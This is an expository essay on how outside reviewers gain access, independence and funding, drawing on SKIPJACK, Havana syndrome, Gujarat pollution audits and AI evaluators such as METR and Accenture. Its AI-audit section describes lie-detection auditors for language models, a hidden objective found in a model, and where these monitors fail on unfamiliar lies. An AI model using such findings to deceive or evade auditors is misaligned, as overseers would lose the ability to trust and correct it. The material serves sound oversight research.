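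That last estimate came from a comparison with DES, the public encryption standard of the time. SKIPJACK used 80-bit keys and DES used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so SKIPJACK had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before breaking SKIPJACK cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

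### What the SKIPJACK reviewers got right and what they left out

The government declassified SKIPJACK on June 24, 1998, so outside cryptographers could test these conclusions. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had written up their first observations by the next day, after several hours of analysis (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, 1998).

Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes a new method that broke a version with one round removed, but only slightly faster than trying every key. The method did not apply directly to the full cipher. The researchers could also break a 32-round version that lacked three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations within seconds on a personal computer.

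The judgment about shortcuts had therefore held up after seven years of public scrutiny, but by a smaller margin than readers of the 1993 report could have guessed. The small margin doesn't prove the design was bad, since the NSA may have wanted a cipher that was no slower than necessary. The claim that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy also held up, because these attackers had the full design.

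The estimate about trying every key had a weaker basis than it seemed. The reviewers were reassured that nobody had demonstrated a way to break DES, and they expected this to remain true for at least several more years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recovered a DES key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The 24 extra bits in SKIPJACK's key still gave it a great deal of protection. But under the reviewers' assumption about computing costs, by 2026 trying every SKIPJACK key would cost only about four times as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

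The more important gap was that the review did not evaluate the whole system. The five reviewers recognized that users' security depended on all of it, including the chips, the stored keys and the police equipment. They began to look at these parts but left the full system to a later report because some parts were still being designed.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined one of the missing parts with far less access. He did not know how SKIPJACK worked, and most details of the escrow mechanism were classified, but the NSA gave him samples of an encryption card that used the same system and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls looking for a question that the hardware could help him answer. He chose to study how the devices stopped people from using the cipher without leaving the government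 a way in. By April 1994 he had found that a person using only the card's ordinary functions could use the strong cipher while making the escrowed key useless to the police.

NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while still enabling lawful wiretaps. Blaze had given good reason to doubt that the wiretaps would work against anyone determined to avoid them, though he had not questioned how well the cipher protected users.

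Blaze's finding also weakened the argument for secrecy. The cleared reviewers had warned that publishing the cipher would let people build devices that skipped the escrow but could still communicate with official ones. Blaze showed that people could do much the same without knowing the design.

Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption product, had complained in July 1993 that the reviewers were looking at only a portion of the system. He was right about the review's scope, but he worried that the government could tamper with the hardware to intercept messages, whereas Blaze found that users could stop the government from reading theirs.

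NIST could have asked whether the system protected users from everyone except police with a court order, and whether it reliably gave those police access. The list of evidence for those questions would have included sample devices and enough time to experiment with them. These would have been much easier to provide than the secret design of a cipher, but reviewers thinking only about the cipher might not have asked for them.

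### Havana syndrome

The SKIPJACK reviewers could examine the algorithm they were asked to assess, but much of the evidence needed by several panels that studied "Havana syndrome" may never have existed. Starting in late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba, and later in other countries, reported suddenly hearing strange sounds or feeling pressure in the head. Many later had dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating.

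JASON studied the matter for the State Department in 2018, using recordings that affected staff had made. It concluded that insects had most likely made the sounds and that microwaves or ultrasound were highly unlikely to be involved. The study was classified, and the public saw a redacted version only in 2021.

For the National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families at Overseas Embassies* (2020), a committee considered several mechanisms and found directed pulses of radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive symptoms. The committee worked without classified information and received incomplete medical information.

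In 2022 a panel of experts convened by the intelligence community had access to classified documents and briefings as well. It concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the core features of some cases, and that ultrasound could too, but only at close range. These conclusions broadly agreed with those of the National Academies. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, because David Relman, who had chaired the National Academies' committee, also took part in the intelligence panel. The panel did not consider who might be responsible.

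In March 2023, most of the seven intelligence agencies reviewing the Havana syndrome incidents judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary had caused them. In an update published in January 2025, five agencies kept that view and two moved away from it. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon against a small number of Americans. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. A year later, CNN reported that the Pentagon had been testing a device, bought in an undercover operation, that some investigators suspected of causing some of the cases.

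Part of this disagreement arises because the groups were answering different questions. A radio-frequency weapon can plausibly explain someone's symptoms even if no foreign government used one. But JASON and the later panels did disagree about radio waves, and the agencies disagreed after reviewing much the same intelligence. The 2022 panel could read far more than the National Academies' committee, but this wider access did little to settle the disagreement.

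The evidence that might have settled the question includes medical examinations from just before and just after each incident, and readings from instruments running at the scene. Even reviewers with higher clearances can't see measurements that nobody took. Reviewers should therefore list the evidence the sponsor refused to show them separately from the evidence that didn't exist. A reader can press the sponsor to reverse a refusal, but where the evidence doesn't exist, the best remedy may be to start collecting it before the next incident.

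### Matching access to the question in AI reviews

Reviewers of an AI model are better placed in one respect, because they can keep producing new evidence as long as they can test the model. How much they can learn depends on what the company lets them do with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. They combine the first two into three access levels:

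- **AL1:** reviewers can put questions to the model and see its answers, but receive minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2:** reviewers also get a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words, and substantial information about it. This might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last one.
- **AL3:** reviewers get full access to the internal workings, can retrain the model for their tests, and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

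The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, and these levels are an attempt to do so.

Reviewers planning a particular study may find it more useful to start from the question they want to answer. The table below matches each kind of access to questions it can help answer. The risk ratings in the last column come from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. They rated a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

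| Access | Questions it can help answer | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Can it do a dangerous task? Do its safeguards hold? | Bypassing safeguards |
| Raw reasoning records | Did it fail because it couldn't do the task, or because it refused? | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Did the company pass on the model's real answer? | Model theft; accidental leaks |
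| Changing the model's internals | What could it do if someone removed its safeguards? | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the review |
| Internal test results and training data | Do the company's own tests support its safety claims? | Accidental leaks; for training data, also copying the company's methods |
| Other internal documents and staff interviews | Does monitoring cover use inside the company? Do staff follow the written procedures? | Not rated |

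A company can grant the access in a later row while refusing that in an earlier one. In the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, the researchers worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

Even with simple querying, what reviewers learn depends on which version of the model they can test. Those who can test only the public version may underestimate what the model can do, because the company's filters block some answers and its usage limits may leave them with too few results. Charnock and colleagues recommend testing before release, when a company can still change its plans. They also point out that a version trained not to refuse requests gives a better idea of the most the model could do.

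Raw reasoning records are the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. Charnock and colleagues say that reviewers with only AL1 access sometimes see this text, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrowed the same levels, place it at AL2. If a report mentions only "AL1 access", readers can't tell whether the reviewers saw any reasoning, so it is safer for the report to list exactly what the reviewers saw.

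### When a look inside the model helps

Companies are especially reluctant to let outsiders look inside their models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much such access improves three kinds of audit. In each, a small neural network acted as the auditor. The researchers varied how much of the audited model this network could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

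The task in the first audit was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, and the researchers trained 1,650 small models for it. Greater access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. This is as expected, because the gap between the groups can be measured from the model's answers alone.

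Another audit tested whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different query. An auditor that could see only the final answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better as it saw more of the calculations behind the answer. A developer can easily substitute a single answer, but it is harder to fake all the intermediate steps so that they fit the original query.

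The third audit tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations but no view of a model's internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With only 100 examples and a view of one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer, it scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from that one layer, the closest to the output. A company might therefore be able to satisfy the auditors of some models without exposing the other layers.

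The auditor achieved these scores on the kind of lie it had trained on, in which models were instructed to deceive. On kinds of lies it had never seen, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and the deepest access. On one kind, it scored close to chance for two of the models. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the auditor learned peculiarities of its training examples.

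These results support asking for internal access to check whether a company is passing on real answers. They support demanding it for general lie detection less strongly, because a reviewer of a new model won't have a collection of its lies to learn from. Better methods might also get more out of the same access. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

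### Documents, interviews and time

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because testing a model reveals little about the company's procedures. It calls for access to the models, governance records, staff interviews and information about how the company allocates its computing power. Many of its authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in expanding them. But the SKIPJACK review illustrates the same point about scope, since a sound component can be part of an unsound system.

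They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in a review's conclusions. These are easy to confuse with the access levels, which describe what reviewers receive. AAL-1, the lowest, matches the best current practice, and auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 requires more nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its practices. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

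Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as whether staff ignore a procedure when a deadline is close. Interviews are harder to check than documents, particularly if the company chooses who talks. Reviewers can ask several people the same question separately and compare the answers with records from the period.

How much reviewers can learn from any kind of access depends on how long they have it. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside reviewers may get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before a model's release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, reviewers may be able to run tests they have already prepared, but they will struggle to design new ones if they find something surprising. If a company offers deep access for a few days, reviewers may learn more by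 asking for less access over a longer period.

### Giving access securely

Hurel and colleagues based their security ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. They describe the ratings as indicative and several of the threats as hypothetical, so the table is a better guide to the order of the risks than to their size. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could tamper with the model's behavior. They rated ordinary querying among the safest, but a competitor could still, for example, copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a large number of its answers.

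Several precautions can reduce these risks without denying reviewers the evidence. A company can let reviewers run approved kinds of analysis on a model's internals without handing over its weights. It can also give them accounts that expire automatically, keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room at its offices, or show certain material to only part of the team under a stricter nondisclosure agreement. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could allow deeper testing, but Charnock and colleagues caution that they must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. All these measures take staff time, which may be scarcest just before a release.

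Some precautions also weaken the review. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log reviewers' sessions and examine the patterns in their queries. This could catch someone trying to copy the model, but it shows the company which tests the reviewers are running. A company could limit the damage by giving the logs only to security staff who have no part in the work under review.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly. But if the company controls the system that writes the summaries, the reviewers still have to rely on the company's account of its own documents. They could ask to choose the system's instructions and to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

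If the company and the reviewers cannot agree on a secure arrangement, the report should record the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. For example, the reviewers might write that they asked for the raw reasoning from a set of hacking tests, but the company supplied only summaries because it feared the reasoning would be copied, so they cannot tell whether the model failed the tests or refused to attempt them.

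## Choosing who appoints and pays the reviewers

A sponsor that shows reviewers every document they ask for can still steer the result by choosing people who won't ask for much. NIST picked the SKIPJACK reviewers, for example, and one of them was working on a product that used the Clipper chip. He may have been fair, and his knowledge of the product was probably useful, but readers of the report had to take his fairness on trust.

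### Four ways to appoint reviewers

Sponsors usually appoint their own reviewers because they know which skills the work needs and who already holds a clearance, and because they are more likely to act on advice from people they respect. But they also know who agrees with them. A program manager who honestly thinks the skeptics are ill-informed will leave them out without feeling that this is improper.

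An outside body can choose the reviewers instead, as the Chief Justice chooses the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The reviewers then don't owe their appointments to the agency. But the outside body may know little about the subject, and in classified work the agency normally still decides who gets a clearance, which lets it veto candidates. The outside body should at least be able to ask why the agency refused someone and to pick the replacement.

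A panel can also choose its own members, as JASON does to keep out political allies. But scientists tend to admire scientists who think as they do, so the panel may keep the same blind spots for decades.

The last option is to draw reviewers by lottery from a list of qualified people. Reviewers gain nothing by going easy on a sponsor, because leniency doesn't improve their odds of being drawn again. However, a lottery doesn't match reviewers to particular jobs, so everyone on the list has to be competent to do any of them. Whoever compiles the list also takes over much of the power the appointer used to have.

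### What US law requires of advisory committees

A US federal agency that sets up an advisory panel with outside members usually has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires the membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view and in the functions the committee performs. It also requires safeguards so that the advice won't be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest." Each committee needs a charter, and a federal official must approve its agenda and attend its meetings, which are normally open to the public.

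The agency that wants the advice generally appoints the members, so under the act the agency must in effect guard against its own influence. The act doesn't specify which points of view a committee needs or how many members should hold each one. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to hear a complaint that certain trade committees had no public health representatives, because it found no meaningful standard in the law for judging whether the committees were balanced.

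The act does not cover committees that the CIA sets up or uses, and outsiders may not know that such a committee exists. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee serving that office by determining that national security prevents it from complying. Pentagon committees remain under the act, but the department can close any meeting that deals with classified information. The balance rule still applies when a committee meets in private, and the public can usually find out who its members are.

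### Two Pentagon boards

The Defense Policy Board advises the secretary of defense on strategy and holds most of its meetings in secret. In March 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported that at least nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts in 2001 and 2002. Richard Perle resigned as chairman that month, after press reports about his business interests, including a contract to help the bankrupt telecommunications company Global Crossing win government approval for its sale to Asian investors. Most of his fee depended on that approval. He remained a board member until 2004, and the Pentagon's inspector general cleared him of breaking ethics rules.

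The board's members had disclosed their financial interests to the Pentagon, but the public could not read the disclosures. The ties don't show that the board gave bad advice. People who understand weapons programs have often worked for the companies that build them. The $76 billion was the value of those companies' contracts, and only a tiny part of it could have reached the nine members. But the board's discussions were also secret, so the public could not find out whether those nine had argued differently from the other members.

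The Defense Business Board, which advises on management, had trouble with the officials who appoint its members. In December 2020, a month after President Trump lost the election, his administration removed nine members and named replacements, including Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, both senior figures in his 2016 campaign. The Federation of American Scientists contrasted these appointments with JASON's practice. In February 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed hundreds of members of the department's advisory committees, including the late appointees, while he reviewed which committees it needed. In April 2025 a later defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also dismissed the committees' members.

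The 1972 act was meant to guard against influence from special interests and from the appointing authority, but it didn't prevent the first in the 2003 case or the second in the 2020 case. It also doesn't protect members from dismissal, so an agency that dislikes the members it inherited can dismiss them all. Dismissing everyone is less suspicious than dismissing only the critics, but it still lets the next secretary choose all the replacements.

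### The Gujarat experiment

The Pentagon cases show how a sponsor can shape a panel but not how much that changes the panel's findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured a similar effect directly in factories, by testing what happened when plants in the Indian state of Gujarat could no longer choose and pay the people who measured their pollution.

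Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included several safeguards that reformers often propose. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

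Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so it is very unlikely that auditors were taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, which had four parts:

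1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the plants in the study themselves.
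4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants in the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same plants. The figures below are calculated from their estimates and cover all the pollutants.

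| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment and central payment | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, false reporting was especially clear in the readings for dust and soot from boilers. Auditors chosen by the plants put 73 percent of these readings just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of the plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

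Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. Because the same firms reported differently under different terms, the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that a sponsor worried about a reviewer's independence should look at the terms of the contract as well as the reviewer's background.

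Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants' readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of its responses to readings just above the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, which also increased the average effect. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the readings were real.

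The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and yields about $7,300 in benefits. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Copying the reform where reviewers are scarce

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody checks their work, auditors can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. A common fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

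Central payment is probably the easiest part to copy, because it requires no extra experts. An agency or company can pay into a fund that someone else controls, at a rate fixed before the review starts.

A lottery keeps some of its value even in a field with only three or four qualified teams. With as few as two, neither can improve its chances of selection by being lenient, provided that the sponsor has no say over who is eligible. But in secret work the sponsor usually has a say, through clearances. A team that expects to be removed from the list of eligible teams for a harsh report has the same incentive to please the sponsor as one that hopes to be rehired. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore keep the list and record every removal.

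Back-checks need a second team, but only for a fraction of the work. They deter less when reviews are rare. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, a Gujarat auditor who invented ten readings would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding one. A panel that writes a single report, with the same chance of a back-check, would avoid one 80 percent of the time. It is therefore better to check part of every review than all of one review in five. In an AI review, another team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, as long as the company keeps that version available.

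Paying reviewers for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to apply to classified programs. It worked there because a second instrument could measure the same chimney a few days later. A judgment about how a weapon will perform in a future war can't be checked that way. A bonus for agreeing with another expert would reward conformity, even when both reviewers were wrong because they shared a mistaken assumption.

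Reviewers of complicated programs also need time to learn them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such settings it may be better to assign auditors for more than a year. Returning factory auditors reported slightly fewer violations, but a new team that spends most of its visit learning the program could easily miss more than that.

### Who should pay

Gujarat's common fund is one of four likely sources of money. The table compares the four sources for a review in which the sponsor still controls access.

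| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Quick, and grows with the amount of work | The sponsor can reward a friendly reviewer with more work |
| Common pool | No single sponsor can cut off the money | The contributors may share an interest in mild reviews |
| Grants and donations | Reviewers can choose their own questions | Donors may have their own ties or lose interest |
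| Public money | Legislators can make it permanent and answer for it | Slow, and exposed to politics |

Public funding may not protect reviewers' independence when the sponsor is part of the government, because an official like Griffin can cut it off until Congress steps in.

A common pool helps most when it has many contributors. With five equal contributors, a company that withdrew would take away a fifth of the budget, whereas a company that paid its reviewer directly could take away all of it. But if the five also sat on the board that spent the money, reviewers would have to worry about annoying the whole industry. The Gujarat fund avoided this because the researchers raised the money and the plants had no control over it.

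Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favorable auditor, and call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is more accepting of payment by the company, and argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in older and larger auditing industries. Unpaid evaluators can only do as much work as their donors will support, and the companies receive a valuable service for nothing. The Gujarat results partly fit both positions, because the fee there rose but the plant no longer paid it.

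### Accenture and METR

Anthropic has tried both approaches. In September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned, meaning roughly that they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

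Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. That is reasonable for a company with no pool to draw on, but the first large contract in a new field therefore follows the model that failed in Gujarat, in which the body under review chooses and pays the reviewer.

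The two companies also do other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture also planned to give Anthropic's programming tool to tens of thousands of its developers, and the companies planned a joint offering for corporate technology chiefs. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore reduce Accenture's sales to its clients. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed this possible conflict. AI researchers proposed in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no significant other business with the lab, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

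Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Its evaluation deal with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and it will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several labs as clients gives Accenture less reason to favor one of them, but it doesn't reduce Accenture's interest in persuading businesses that AI models in general are safe to buy.

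A firm's total revenue can be a misleading guide to the pressure on the people doing the work. Accenture could argue that it is too big to need Anthropic's money, since even the whole $1 billion, paid over five years, would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue, which is around $70 billion a year. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of the Houston office, which handled the audit. It would be more informative to know how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic, and whether the evaluators' pay depends on keeping the account.

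METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations, plus a small amount of income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and METR put its share at about $17 million in 2024. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's *Why donate?* says that this variety of donors protects its independence, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

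This rule appears to be stricter than METR's earlier practice. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding. She gave this openness to donations and METR's free use of the labs' models as examples of its conflicting incentives.

METR still accepts free use of companies' models, which it describes as significant. Accepting tokens is easier to defend than accepting cash, because METR can't pay salaries with them and couldn't test a model without using it. But the tokens save it money it would otherwise have to raise, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could withdraw them at any time. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased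 models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." It could reduce the problem by publishing the market value of the tokens each company gives it and paying for those it uses in research and engineering.

Reviewers who refuse payment can still be influenced in other ways. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

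### A small field

Critics of the AI evaluators worry about friendships and careers as well as money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with lab staff. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apollo Research got early funding from a foundation that had also given money to OpenAI.

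Some critics within the AI safety movement think these ties matter more than any single payment. People who share funders, former employers and friends may worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. An evaluator who might want a job at a lab in two years has an incentive to seem reasonable to its staff. An evaluator with friends at the lab will have to face them after a harsh report.

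The usual reply is that hardly anyone else could do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, said that reviewers need real expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed those of the people they review. Defenders add that financial regulators hire from banks too, and that judging evaluators by their decisions is fairer than judging them by their acquaintances.

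That last argument would be stronger if outsiders could see the decisions. Most of them leave no trace in the finished report, so readers must rely on indirect evidence such as shared funders and former jobs. Such evidence is weak in any individual case. For example, Morell, a former CIA official, joined the criticism of the NSA's telephone program.

The shortage of qualified reviewers excuses some of these ties, but not all. A person who can design a test for sabotage by an AI model has very likely worked with people at the labs. That doesn't explain why evaluators need to share a building with lab staff, or why the reviewing firm should also sell the lab's products. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. These would keep reviewers from hoping for a job at the lab the next year, but would also shrink the pool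 of reviewers for a while.

Much of a review requires less specialized skill. Someone who has inspected nuclear plants can check whether a lab's staff follow their own procedures, and an accountant can trace how the lab used its computing power. An appointing body could reserve specialists for the tests only they can run, and assign control of the interviews, records and final wording to people who have never worked in the industry and aren't likely to.

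## Protecting reviewers against losing access

Even a well-chosen and properly paid reviewer can lose access after giving an unwelcome answer. The sponsor can revoke a clearance, cancel a contract, dismiss a board's members, or fire an employee who was helping the reviewers. US law and custom give only weak protection in each case.

| How access ends | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked clearance | Written reasons and an appeal inside the agency | Courts rarely examine the agency's judgment |
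| Cancelled contract | Other sponsors, or pressure from Congress | Nobody can make the old sponsor open its programs |
| Dismissed board members | Limits on removal, if Congress wrote them into law | Many boards have no such limits |
| Dismissed inside contact | Whistleblower law | Ordinary help to a reviewer may not count as whistleblowing |

Losing a clearance is usually the most serious of these for an individual, because it closes every secret program at once.

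### Oppenheimer's clearance

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory during World War II and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on nuclear weapons. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work and thought the effort would divert material from ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected morally to a weapon that had no upper limit on its power and would mainly kill civilians. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

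Oppenheimer kept his clearance for almost four more years, and stayed on as a consultant after leaving the committee in 1952. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. In December Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman and an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, told Oppenheimer that the AEC was suspending his clearance. Nearly all the charges concerned his ties to communists before and during the war, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him in the 1940s. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

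After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC agreed by four votes to one on June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Isidor Rabi, another member of the advisory committee, had testified that the AEC could simply have stopped consulting Oppenheimer if it no longer wanted his advice.

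The AEC's majority said it based its decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, and that he had been entitled to his opinion about the bomb. The other scientists who gave the same advice in 1949 kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded him as the committee's chairman, so the advice alone can't explain why Oppenheimer lost his clearance. But it earned him powerful enemies, and his past gave them grounds to act. A reviewer today with foreign relatives or old debts could be similarly vulnerable. One protection would be a rule that an agency can't revoke a clearance over facts it has already examined and accepted, unless it has new evidence.

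The hearing was also unfair. The AEC's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with them and passed on what it heard. In December 2022, more than 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

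### What courts will review

The executive order that now governs clearances gives people more protection than Oppenheimer had. Someone who loses a clearance gets written reasons, as detailed as national security permits, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of the agency appoints the panel and can suspend the whole procedure by certifying that it would damage national security.

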